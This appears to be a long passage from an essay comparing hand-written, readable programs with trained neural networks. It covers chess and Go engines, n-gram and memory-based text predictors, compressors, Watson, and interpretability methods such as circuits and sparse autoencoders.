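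Stockfish did this on a larger scale. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it also blended middlegame and endgame values, in steps of about 1/256 of a pawn. A participant in the forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* lists mobility, threats, passed pawns and space among its evaluation terms.

### Ten versions of Stockfish

Segerie and Gédéon counted about 14,000 lines of code in Stockfish from version 1 to version 10. Over those versions, its rating rose by 780 points, from 2748 to 3528, which would give version 10 an expected score of 99% against version 1. The programmers often deleted code. According to figures on Stockfish's blog, five of the releases from 2.0 to 5 together removed about 3,150 more lines than they added.

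Since version 3, in 2013, the Stockfish project has tested changes with Fishtest, a system that runs on volunteers' computers. When someone proposes a change, the computers play thousands of fast games between the engine with the change and the engine without it. A change meant to make the engine stronger is accepted only if the results show convincingly that it does. A test with 100,000 games can detect a difference of 2 or 3 Elo points, which changes the expected score by less than half a percentage point.

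Stockfish comes closer than any other project to the loop of pull requests that Segerie and Gédéon want, and that loop produced a readable program far stronger than human players. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, released in January 2020, could match the human world champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, on an ordinary four-core processor. But the programmers were improving the search as well as the scoring function, so the rating gain doesn't show how much chess knowledge they wrote down.

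### The AlphaZero matches

In the 100-game match that DeepMind reported in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish 8, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64% or a lead of about 100 Elo points. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, was among those who objected to the conditions. The fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions was very little for 64 processor threads. The version of Stockfish was also a year old and had no opening book.

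DeepMind's 2018 paper in *Science* dealt with most of these complaints. It reported 1,000 games against Stockfish, with three hours for each side and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, for a score of 57% and a lead of about 50 Elo points. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with an opening book. The two programs still ran on different kinds of hardware.

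Stockfish then kept improving without a network. Its developers estimated that version 11 was 150 rating points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. That is more than AlphaZero's lead in either match, but Stockfish 11 never played AlphaZero, and gains over earlier versions of the same engine tend to shrink against other opponents. Matches against Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers built from DeepMind's published description of AlphaZero, are better evidence. TCEC is a leading championship for chess engines. Leela and the hand-written Stockfish met in four TCEC finals that ended in 2019 and 2020, and each won two. Stockfish won the last of them, in the summer of 2020, by 53.5 points to 46.5.

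For chess alone, the answer to Segerie and Gédéon's crux is probably yes. A program with no trained network matched AlphaZero's method by using features that people had named and examining nearly a thousand times as many positions per second.

### A small network takes over the scoring

Weeks later, in August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network to the engine. They kept the alpha-beta search and used the network to score positions. The design, called NNUE, came from shogi programs. Its inputs were little more than where the pieces stood, and most of its roughly 10 million weights were in the first layer. A move changes only a few of that layer's inputs, so the engine can update the layer's previous output instead of recomputing it, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

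Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports the first results. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of 93 points. In 40,000 slower games, the lead was 89 points. The first networks were trained on scores that the hand-written engine produced by searching ahead, so they could estimate from a position alone some of what the old engine had to search to find. Later networks did better. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of its documentation, puts the hand-written function about 250 points behind, even though the engine typically examines only half as many positions per second with the network.

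At first the developers kept both the network and the hand-written function. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a change from the same month that used the network when material was fairly even and the hand-written function otherwise, which gained about 20 points. By 2023 the old function handled only positions that were nearly decided. In a test over 100,000 games, the engine lost about 2 points without it, so the developers deleted it, along with roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) reposts their explanation that they had kept the code in case it led to useful inputs for the network or the search, but that it never did.

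Some human ideas about chess have since returned to Stockfish in a smaller role, as inputs to its network. Stockfish 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 dropped the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. People choose these inputs, but their weights are learned in training. The network is now trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela's networks, so Stockfish's knowledge of chess comes partly from AlphaZero's method.

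### The gap today

The 250-point gap is the cleanest figure available because the comparison changes the scoring but not the search. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a current network. Versions 18 and 19 each gained up to about 45 points over their predecessors, partly through better networks, so the gap may have grown.

Public rating lists suggest a smaller gap. On the May 2026 blitz list of CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess engines, Stockfish 17.1 has a rating of 3792. Houdini 6, a hand-written engine from 2017, has 3520, using half as many processor cores. Stockfish 11, also hand-written, was 89 points ahead of a version of Houdini 6 on an older CCRL list that rebel13.nl's *How strong is Stockfish 11* quotes. Subtracting that lead from the 272-point gap between Houdini 6 and Stockfish 17.1 gives a rough estimate of about 183 points between the two Stockfish versions.

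| Network | Hand-written rival | Elo gap | Expected score for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Stockfish network, 2020 | Stockfish's own function | About 90 | 63% |
| Stockfish network, 2023 | Stockfish's own function | About 250 | 81% |
| Stockfish 17.1 | Houdini 6 | 272 | 83% |
| Stockfish 17.1 | Stockfish 11 (rough estimate) | 183 | 74% |

A reasonable guess is that the best neural network engine is 200 to 300 Elo points stronger than the best explicit engine, which would give the network an expected score of 76% to 85%.

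The comparison also slightly overstates the network's advantage, because the developers stopped working on the hand-written function in 2020. Engines using that function still gained from improvements to the search. In the forum discussion, one tester found that Stockfish 16 with its network switched off was 30 to 40 points stronger than the last version without one. Three more years of work on the function itself might have narrowed the gap, though the people who knew it best evidently didn't think it was worth trying.

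A classical search can match the AlphaZero-style search that Leela uses, as long as a neural network scores the positions. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18, which pairs a classical search with a network, at 4093 and Leela at 4080 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting position. The difference is within the margin of error.

### Why Go resisted

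A Go player may place a stone on almost any free point of a 361-point board, and a full game can last 300 moves. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, the robotics researcher Eric Jang very roughly estimates the number of possible games at 361³⁰⁰. Chess is also too large to search to the end, but a chess engine can stop after a few moves and count the pieces, which usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead.

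Counting stones is a poor way to tell who is winning at Go. A player may sacrifice a group of stones to gain more elsewhere, and whether a group will survive can depend on a fight many moves away. Strong players agree that a surrounded group is dead and stop playing perhaps 100 moves before the board is full, but they can rarely reduce that judgement to a formula. GNU Go, the best-known program of the older kind, relied on hand-written patterns and rules about when groups live or die, and played at the level of a middling amateur.

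From 2006, programmers found a way round the missing scoring function. To judge a position, the program plays random moves until the game ends, notes who won and repeats this thousands of times. The share of wins serves as the score. A tree search decides which move to try next by picking the one with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where w is the number of wins in the n playouts that began with that move, N is the number of playouts for all moves together and c is a constant. Suppose there are two moves and c = 1. A move with 6 wins in 10 playouts gets 1.11, and a move with 2 wins in 4 gets 1.31. The program tries the move with the poorer record next, because it has tested that move less.

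MoGo, one of the first programs of this type, won only about 40% of its games against GNU Go on a 9×9 board when its playouts used purely random moves. It won about 80% after its programmers added a few simple patterns for choosing sensible replies. By 2013 a rival, Crazy Stone, could beat a Japanese professional on the full board if it started with four extra stones. Crazy Stone also used pattern weights learned from human games, so it was not entirely hand-written.

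DeepMind's papers of 2016 and 2017 rated the main programs on one scale:

| Program | Deep network | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | No | 431 |
| Fuego | No | 1148 |
| Pachi | No | 1298 |
| AlphaGo with its networks switched off | No | 1457 |
| Zen | No | 1888 |
| Crazy Stone | No | 1929 |
| AlphaGo on one machine, 2015 | Yes | 2890 |
| AlphaGo as it played Lee Sedol, 2016 | Yes | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Yes | 5185 |

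AlphaGo was rated 961 Elo points above Crazy Stone, which means an expected score of 99.6%, and it won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. It learned partly from human games, whereas AlphaGo Zero, the direct forerunner of AlphaZero, learned only by playing itself. Against AlphaGo Zero, the Elo formula gives Crazy Stone less than one point in 100 million games. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, but the rating gap behind it is far larger than the 200 to 300 points at stake in chess.

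No Go program without a trained network seems to have come near AlphaGo since, although an AI system has written the weights of a network for the 9×9 board by hand. Programmers have had little reason to try. Jang, who recently rebuilt AlphaGo with the help of language models, says that work which once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing to train a network. The absence of a strong plain-coded program therefore reflects people giving up on the approach around 2016 more than it reflects what AI programmers could do now.

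Explicit rules could still be useful in Go. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a much stronger program than the early AlphaGo, in most of their games. The opponent let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group and then surrounded it, while KataGo's network kept rating the group as safe. A few lines of code can count the free points next to a group. An amateur learned this strategy and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

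### AlphaZero's network without its search

The search in these programs is ordinary code, so the network's own contribution is harder to replace. DeepMind measured this contribution for AlphaGo Zero by having it play the move that the network rated most probable, without any search. Its rating fell from 5185 to 3055, which was still more than 1,100 points above Crazy Stone, a program that searched through many thousands of playouts before each move. A plain-coded program would need to match a good part of the network's skill at choosing moves before better search could help it much.

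Networks also depend on search in chess. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team found that AlphaZero's chess network lost hundreds of rating points without it. They then trained a larger network, with 270 million weights, to predict the scores that Stockfish reaches by searching. It achieved a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess without looking ahead, so a large enough network can replace much of the search. This makes the system less readable, because it replaces calculations that anyone can follow with unreadable weights.

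### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Segerie and Gédéon's best reason for hope is that researchers have extracted some knowledge from AlphaZero. In 2021 Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched its chess network for the concepts in Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function. They could calculate many of these concepts, including material, from the network's internal numbers using simple formulas. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it had learned these concepts on its own.

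Lisa Schut and colleagues went looking for ideas that people did not already have, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They took positions in which AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another. For each position along a line, the network has a list of internal numbers, z. The researchers searched for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

v · z(better line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

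at each step. Such a v is a direction inside the network that separates the play AlphaZero chose from the play it rejected, and the researchers treated it as a candidate concept.

They then filtered the candidates for concepts that were both teachable and new. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training a weaker version of the network on positions that showed it strongly, then checking whether the weaker network chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other positions with the same concept. They tested whether it was new by comparing how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from human games could reproduce it, and kept the concepts that the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced better.

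Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They attempted one set without help, studied AlphaZero's moves and lines of play for a second set, then attempted a third set of new positions. All four scored higher on the third set than on the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The result is encouraging, but each set had only a dozen or so puzzles, and no comparison group of grandmasters practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves.

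Even if the grandmasters learned something new, nobody had put it into words. The researchers showed them positions and moves without a definition, and the players drew their own conclusions. They may have acquired the kind of knowledge that lets people count palm trees, which is just as hard to program when a grandmaster has it. The list v is exact, but it is a formula about the network's internal numbers, so a program would have to run the network before evaluating it for a new position.

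To turn a concept into code, someone would have to write a function that takes a position and returns a number, and show that it agrees with v on positions they didn't use to write it. "White has two bishops" takes one line of code. An idea such as giving up a pawn to restrict the opponent's pieces for the next 20 moves needs many conditions about when the sacrifice works, and the network may encode those conditions outside v. The programmer would then have to add the function to the engine's score without duplicating existing terms. In chess, someone could test the result by adding the coded concepts to Stockfish's old scoring function and using the existing Fishtest system to play the games, but nobody seems to have done so.

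## Predicting text with counts and rules: how near to GPT-2

GPT-2's task is to predict the next token in a text. A program's performance on this task is easy to score by running it on unseen text and recording the probability it gives to each token before that token is revealed. Programmers were writing readable programs for this task long before transformers existed, and some of those programs predict better than one would expect from their age.

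### Perplexity

Researchers usually report the result as perplexity. If the program gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the N tokens that actually occurred, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

For a text of two tokens, with probabilities of ½ and ⅛:

average error = (0.69 + 2.08) / 2 = 1.39
perplexity = exp(1.39) = 4

A perplexity of 4 means the program did as well as if it had faced four equally likely tokens each time, so lower is better. Karpathy's name generator, with its error of 2.37, has a perplexity of about 10.7 per letter, compared with 27 for equal guesses. If a program gives zero probability to even one token that appears in the text, its perplexity is infinite, however good its other predictions are. Two programs' perplexities are comparable only when both read the same text and split it into the same tokens.

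### Counting what came next

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. An n-gram model predicts the last one from the n − 1 before it, by counting:

p(next token | context) = count(context + next token) / count(context)

If "a cup of" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "tea" follows it 300 times, the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.3. Anyone can look up the counts, correct them or trace them to the sentences they came from.

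If "a cup of rooibos" never occurs in the text, the formula gives "rooibos" a probability of zero after "a cup of". A simple remedy, which Google researchers named "stupid backoff" in 2007, is to drop the first word of the context and multiply the new estimate by 0.4. If "cup of" occurs 2,000 times and "rooibos" follows it twice, the score is 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004. These scores don't add up to 1, so they aren't true probabilities.

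Kneser-Ney smoothing, from 1995, does produce true probabilities. It subtracts a fixed discount, d, from every count and gives the freed probability to the shorter context:

p(w | context) = max(count(context + w) − d, 0) / count(context) + λ · p(w | shorter context)

λ is d times the number of different tokens seen after the context, divided by the context's count. If "a cup of" appears 1,000 times, 60 different tokens follow it, and d is 0.75, then 4.5% of the probability comes from the shorter context. In the shorter contexts, the method counts how many different words a word has followed. "Francisco" is common but nearly always follows "San", so it gets a low probability after anything else.

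Smoothing has to estimate probabilities for the many token sequences that never appear in the training text. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences. *Memory-based Language Models* (van den Bosch, Risco Patón and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-2's training text had 8.9 billion tokens. Even if no five-token sequence were repeated, that text could contain only about one in 36 trillion of the possible sequences.

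Most of those sequences are gibberish, though, so the calculation makes counting look more hopeless than it is. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the context in real documents had occurred before in a collection of 360 billion tokens. For over 90% of tokens, the four tokens before them had appeared together in the collection. But for about half of the tokens, the longest match was six tokens or fewer, whereas GPT-2 can use up to 1,024.

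### The measured gap

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) compares a Kneser-Ney model with Pythia, a family of transformers of different sizes, all trained on the same data. The test text was WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Predictor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney, two tokens of context | 473 |
| Pythia, 14 million weights | 104 |
| Pythia, 70 million | 49 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 28 |
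| Pythia, 410 million | 16 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 13 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 12 |

The smallest network's perplexity is under a quarter of the n-gram model's, and the largest network's is one-fortieth of it. Larger networks also depend more on word order. When Saldaña Ulloa shuffled the words within short stretches of text, the networks lost more accuracy than the n-gram model did, and the difference grew with network size.

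This was a weak n-gram model, since it used only two tokens of context, and some of the gap may come from differences in training text. An n-gram model did much better on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large set of news sentences in random order. In 2013 Google researchers trained a Kneser-Ney model on it, using four words of context, and got a perplexity of 67.6. OpenAI later reported 75.2 for the smallest GPT-2 and 42.2 for the largest.

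The n-gram model, a table of counts, beat the smallest GPT-2 on that benchmark. The comparison favoured the n-gram model, which had learned from the same news sources as the test sentences, while GPT-2 had not been trained on them. The sentences were also in random order, so GPT-2 could not use earlier ones as context. By the time GPT-2 appeared, neural networks trained on the benchmark had reached a perplexity of 21.8, less than a third of the n-gram model's.

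### Infini-gram

Infini-gram is one attempt to overcome short contexts by removing the limit on their length. To predict a token, it finds the longest stretch of text immediately before it that also occurs in its collection, and predicts from what followed that stretch there. Liu and colleagues built it over 5 trillion tokens.

Infini-gram can count how often a token sequence of any length occurs in a collection of text. A table of counts for every length would be too large to store, since five-token sequences alone would take 28 terabytes for a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. Infini-gram instead stores the text and a list of every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "a cup of" are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program counts them by finding the positions of the first and the last. For 1.4 trillion tokens, the text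 and the list take 10 terabytes of disk, and each count takes less than 20 milliseconds.

In tests using the collection of 360 billion tokens, infini-gram gave the actual next token a probability above one half 47% of the time. A model limited to five-token sequences did so 29% of the time. When at least 15 tokens of context matched, infini-gram was right more than 75% of the time. It was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases, and names such as "Trinity College", but poor at starting names, which often requires knowing a fact.

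Infini-gram fails on new sentences because it needs an exact match. Text about a tired dog doesn't help it predict text about a weary one. The longest match may also have occurred only once, in a document about something else, and infini-gram doesn't use any context before the match. More than half of its predictions put all the probability on one token. Those predictions were right 75% of the time, but the wrong ones gave the true token a probability of zero, which is why Liu and colleagues report no perplexity for infini-gram alone.

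Mixing the count-based predictions with those of the smallest GPT-2 reduced its perplexity from 22.9 to 13.6 on a varied collection of test documents. The largest GPT-2, which is 13 times as large, scored 14.6 without the counts. But GPT-2 had never trained on this collection, and the counts came from about 40 times as much text as its training data. A network of similar size that had trained on the collection improved less, from 14.1 to 10.8.

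The mixed system had better perplexity but didn't write better text. In preliminary tests, it could choose a completely irrelevant token and then wander off the subject. Perplexity is scored one token at a time on existing text, so an occasional mistake has little effect on it. When the system generates text, however, it has to continue from its own mistakes. Infini-gram has been used more for searching training data, and in *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues have since shrunk the index to 44% of the size of the text.

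Counts can also help a network while it trains. Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The COUNT*, gave transformers a table of the most likely next tokens for each recent context and added a weighted mixture of those tokens to the network's input. Ordinary transformers needed 46% to 89% more computation to predict text equally well, but the table took up as much as 797 gigabytes. People can read and correct the table, and replacing part of it with counts from legal or mathematical text improved predictions in those fields without retraining. However, the table only adds to the network's input, so the network can override a correction.

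### How much of a network is n-grams?

A network might still be doing something like counting, with a better way of choosing what to count. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested this on a transformer with 160 million weights, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

Nguyen's rules extend ordinary n-grams. For each of the last seven tokens, a rule can keep the token, drop it or let any token stand in its place. For example, given "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words, and another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog". After "Roxy loved to", the network and its best-fitting rule both predicted "play", but the story continued with "climb".

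For 79% of the network's predictions, the closest rule ranked the same token first. The figure was 68% for a larger network trained on Wikipedia. These figures don't show that a few hundred readable rules could replace most of the network, because Nguyen picked the closest rule for each prediction after seeing what the network had predicted. With so many rules to choose from, some will agree by luck. A single fixed procedure, which always used the longest matching context of up to seven tokens, agreed with the network 56.7% of the time.

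A working program would need code to choose which rule to use, and much of the network's skill may lie in that choice. Nguyen says the rules describe the predictions but do not explain them. Children's stories are also an easy case. On Wikipedia text, Saldaña Ulloa's simple n-gram model shared only 29% of its top predictions with a Pythia network of the same size.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) examines small transformers that predict artificial sequences from earlier parts of the same sequence. The networks gave some weight to partial matches and combined contexts of different lengths, much as classical smoothing does. A programmer could write this method down, at least for sequences generated by simple random rules. Predicting English also requires information about which words can stand in for each other, which counts of exact matches don't provide.

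### What the best compressors contain

A file compressor is also a text predictor. If it assigns the next symbol probability p, it can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make smaller files. Compressed file sizes are therefore another measure of how well readable methods can predict text, and programmers have competed for decades to reduce them.

On a standard file, the first 100 million bytes of an old copy of English Wikipedia, published results compare as follows:

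| Program | Trained networks inside | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ppmd | None | 1.71 |
| cmix | Small ones, trained as it reads | 1.17 |
| GPT-2, smallest | 124 million weights | 1.16 |
| GPT-2, largest | 1.5 billion weights | 0.93 |

Ppmd works by counting with backoff, like an n-gram model over characters. Cmix runs a large number of hand-designed predictors side by side, which look at such things as the last few letters, the current word or the position in a table. It inherits much of this design from Matt Mahoney's PAQ programs, which combine the predictors with a very small network. If predictor i gives the next bit a probability pᵢ of being 1, the combined probability is

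p = σ(Σ wᵢ · ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). After each bit, the program raises the weights of the predictors that were right and lowers the others. This is gradient descent, but each weight has a plain meaning, namely how far to trust one predictor in the present circumstances. Cmix also contains a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from one symbol to the next and is much harder to read.

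cmix's near tie with the smallest GPT-2 is impressive because cmix starts each file with no information about English. GPT-2 had already trained on web pages, though OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from them, and its score doesn't include the size of its weights. However, cmix keeps learning throughout the file, and its score is an average over the whole file.

The recent record-holding text compressors all contain neural networks. In 2024 a program derived from cmix won the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia on limited hardware. It reduced the file to about 111 million bytes. Without the hardware limits, Fabrice Bellard's NNCP, which trains a transformer as it processes the text, has done slightly better than cmix on the same file. These results support Segerie and Gédéon's hope for hybrids with small networks more than their hope for pure code.

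### Watson

Watson worked with language differently, by combining many specialised programs. It parsed each *Jeopardy!* clue to find out what kind of answer was needed, then searched about 200 million pages of stored text for candidates. More than 100 scoring methods checked each candidate, testing, for instance, whether it was the right kind of thing or whether the dates fitted. A statistical formula with weights learned from old clues combined the scores into a confidence level, and Watson buzzed only if that was high enough.

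Segerie and Gédéon base their estimate of 100 person-years on a team of about 15 people working for about five years, which comes to 75. With that effort, IBM built Watson, which answered factual questions far better than GPT-2 did eight years later, and whose mistakes its engineers could investigate. For example, Watson answered "Toronto" instead of "Chicago" to a clue about a city's two airports in the category "U.S. Cities". The developers explained that it had learned to give little weight to category names because they are often a poor guide to the type of answer.

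Watson could not continue a paragraph, summarise an article or hold a conversation. Its parts produced a short answer with a confidence level, and none of them gave probabilities for the next word of an arbitrary text. It also could not hear the other contestants, and once repeated a wrong answer that Ken Jennings had just given.

Moving Watson to a new subject took a new engineering project. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer treatment and shelved it without using it on patients. Auditors also criticised the contracts, so the technology may not be the only reason the project failed. There is no perplexity figure for Watson, but it fits the pattern of the other explicit systems, which did well on tasks their builders had defined.

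### The nearest direct attempt

No system built from readable code seems to have matched GPT-2 at predicting open text, except in favourable cases such as the shuffled news sentences. The closest direct attempt is probably OLIFANT, which van den Bosch and colleagues tested against GPT-2 on educational web pages, using GPT-2's tokens.

OLIFANT stores its training text in a tree, indexed by the last four tokens. If it can't match all four, its main version looks for the stored examples that match best. Given the words "membrane was synthesized", it found 20 examples that shared the last two tokens, and most of them continued with "by". The right answer was "through", which none of them contained. Anyone can inspect those 20 examples and see why OLIFANT was wrong.

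OLIFANT predicted roughly 31% of tokens correctly after training on 5.5 billion tokens, according to a line its developers fitted to their results. They describe its best performance as "only approaching" GPT-2's. It gave the correct next token a nonzero probability only 63% of the time, whereas GPT-2 always does. OLIFANT's published perplexities look better than GPT-2's because they leave out the other 37% of tokens. Its advantages are that it runs quickly on ordinary processors and uses far less electricity.

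Other designs are at an earlier stage. In *Position Paper*, Zanzotto, Ruzzetti and colleagues propose MeMo, a language model that explicitly stores token sequences in layers of memory, so that an engineer could make it forget a particular text.

OLIFANT was still improving when its makers ran out of memory. Above a billion training tokens, each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points. They project an accuracy of nearly 48% at a trillion tokens, which might match or beat GPT-2's. That projection is based on five measurements and assumes that four tokens of context will still be enough. If OLIFANT's tree kept growing at the same rate, it would need up to 50 terabytes of memory, about 8,000 times as much as GPT-2's weights.

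## Taking a trained network apart into readable pieces

OLIFANT has to learn everything from text, although GPT-2's 6 gigabytes of weights already contain much of what it needs. If researchers could extract that knowledge from the weights into explicit parts, plain code could contain whatever a network learns in training, even if nobody could have written it from scratch. Tegmark's plan to export knowledge from networks as code also depends on this kind of extraction.

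Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Its most useful experiments for this question replace part of a network with an explanation of that part and measure how much worse the network predicts.

### Why one unit does several jobs

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as being written in French. Networks would be easier to read if each unit stood for one feature, but in language models most units respond to several unrelated ones. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

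In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five as directions spaced evenly around a circle.

Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap. To read a feature, the network measures how far the two numbers point in that feature's direction. With features A to E in order around the circle, the readings are:

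| Feature | Only A present | A and C present |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.50 |

If the next units subtract 0.31 and turn negative results into zero, only A correctly stays above zero in the first case, but in the second case only B does, although B is absent. Such errors are rare if the features are rare. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are present at once about 8% of the time, compared with 81% if each is present half the time.

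Superposition makes networks compact, because the number of directions that barely overlap grows exponentially with the number of units. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats interference between features as the drawback of that extra capacity. Superposition also makes networks hard to split, because removing or editing one unit disturbs every feature that uses it. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger network in which each feature has its own unit. If they are right, a readable version exists but is larger. They also say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

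### One circuit in GPT-2

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the smallest GPT-2 prefers "Mary" to "John". A programmer could get the same result by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice and printing the one that is left. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 does it. The network has 144 attention heads, 12 in each layer, and each head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers found 26 heads that do most of the work, in roughly these steps:

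1. At the second "John", some heads look back to the first "John" and record its position. Other heads get the same information from the word after the first "John".
2. At the last word, "to", four heads read this record and send on a signal that reduces attention to "John".
3. Three later heads, also at "to", look back at the names. Because of the signal they attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy it to the output.

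To find these heads, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on the same sentence with three unrelated names, then measured how far GPT-2's preference for "Mary" fell. They also predicted that if the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

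On ordinary sentences, the average gap between the two names' scores was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. When the researchers froze every attention head outside the circuit at its average output, the gap was still 87% as large, which corresponds to odds of about 22 to 1.

That 87% overstates how complete the explanation is. The experiment left the small networks between the attention steps running, and GPT-2 can't do the task without them. When the researchers disabled the three heads that copy the name, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. In the hardest test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full network. A complete circuit would have lost as much as the network did, but for some choices of heads the two gaps differed by up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.

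The score also compares only two names. GPT-2 gave the right name a probability of 49% on average, so about half of its prediction went to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) repeated the task with its own prompts, and GPT-2 got 79.7% right. So the circuit is a good account of how GPT-2 chooses between two names, but it can't run without the rest of the network, and it leaves out a language model's many other behaviours.

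### Sparse autoencoders

Attention heads are large units that may each do several jobs. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by finding the features themselves. It is a small extra network that takes a list of a model's internal numbers, h, and computes

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is much longer than h. Training adjusts U, D, b and c so that ĥ is close to h while nearly all the entries of z are zero. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction in D, and researchers hope that each stands for one feature. A language model can then describe a latent by looking at the passages that activate it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applies the method to the smallest GPT-2 and to GPT-4.

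To find out what the latents miss, researchers replace h with ĥ and let the rest of the model run. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines the resulting rise in prediction error as the splice cost. The splice cost can be large. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) put one autoencoder into one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million weights, and the model then predicted about as badly as a version trained on only 10% of the text.

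Adding latents helps, but less and less. In a survey of the field, Shi, Li and colleagues (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026) quote a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 9B. With n latents, the share of the variation in h that the autoencoder fails to reproduce is about

0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

That gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. If the curve continued, adding more latents would never bring the figure below 18.6%, though nobody has tested that far.

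The descriptions can also be wrong. One latent in a smaller Gemma model seemed to detect words beginning with S, and mostly did, but it was not active on "short" because a more specific latent was active instead. An engineer who relied on the description would not know about this exception. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders whose directions stayed fixed at random values. These scored 0.87 on a test of how well descriptions predict when latents are active, while ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90. A good score on that test is therefore weak evidence that training has found the network's own features.

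Other researchers connect latents into graphs that trace how a model reached an answer. In an 18-layer model, 39% of the influence, measured by weighted paths, ran through the part that the latents failed to reproduce. Lindsey and colleagues judged that such graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Even a perfect autoencoder would not be plain code, because evaluating a latent requires running the network. The same is true of the concepts from AlphaZero.

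### Replacing a layer with written explanations

Paulo and Belrose tried to remove that dependence for part of one layer by predicting the latents from English descriptions. They worked on the small network in Pythia's sixth layer that transforms each token's list of numbers separately. First they trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to produce a component's output from its input, so it can replace the component. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, with 32 active for any one token.

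A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each latent. Meta's Llama 3 8B then read each explanation alongside a passage of text and rated how active the latent should be at the last token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that each latent was active about as often and as strongly as it really was, kept the 32 highest, and ran the rest of Pythia as usual.

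With the transcoder alone, Pythia predicted about as well as a version trained on 25% of the text. With the written explanations, it predicted only about as well as a version trained on 10% to 15% of the text, which was about the same as switching the component off. Replacing only some of the latents was hardly better than setting those latents to zero. Without the rescaling, Pythia predicted about as badly as a version that had barely been trained.

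Paulo and Belrose blame vague explanations. Only 32 of the 32,768 latents should be active, so a predictor that correctly rules out 99% of the inactive ones still wrongly marks more than 300 as active, about ten times the number that should be. Llama ruled out only about 80%, so it wrongly marked more than 6,000. An explanation such as "words about sport" may be a fair summary of a latent but far too imprecise to run.

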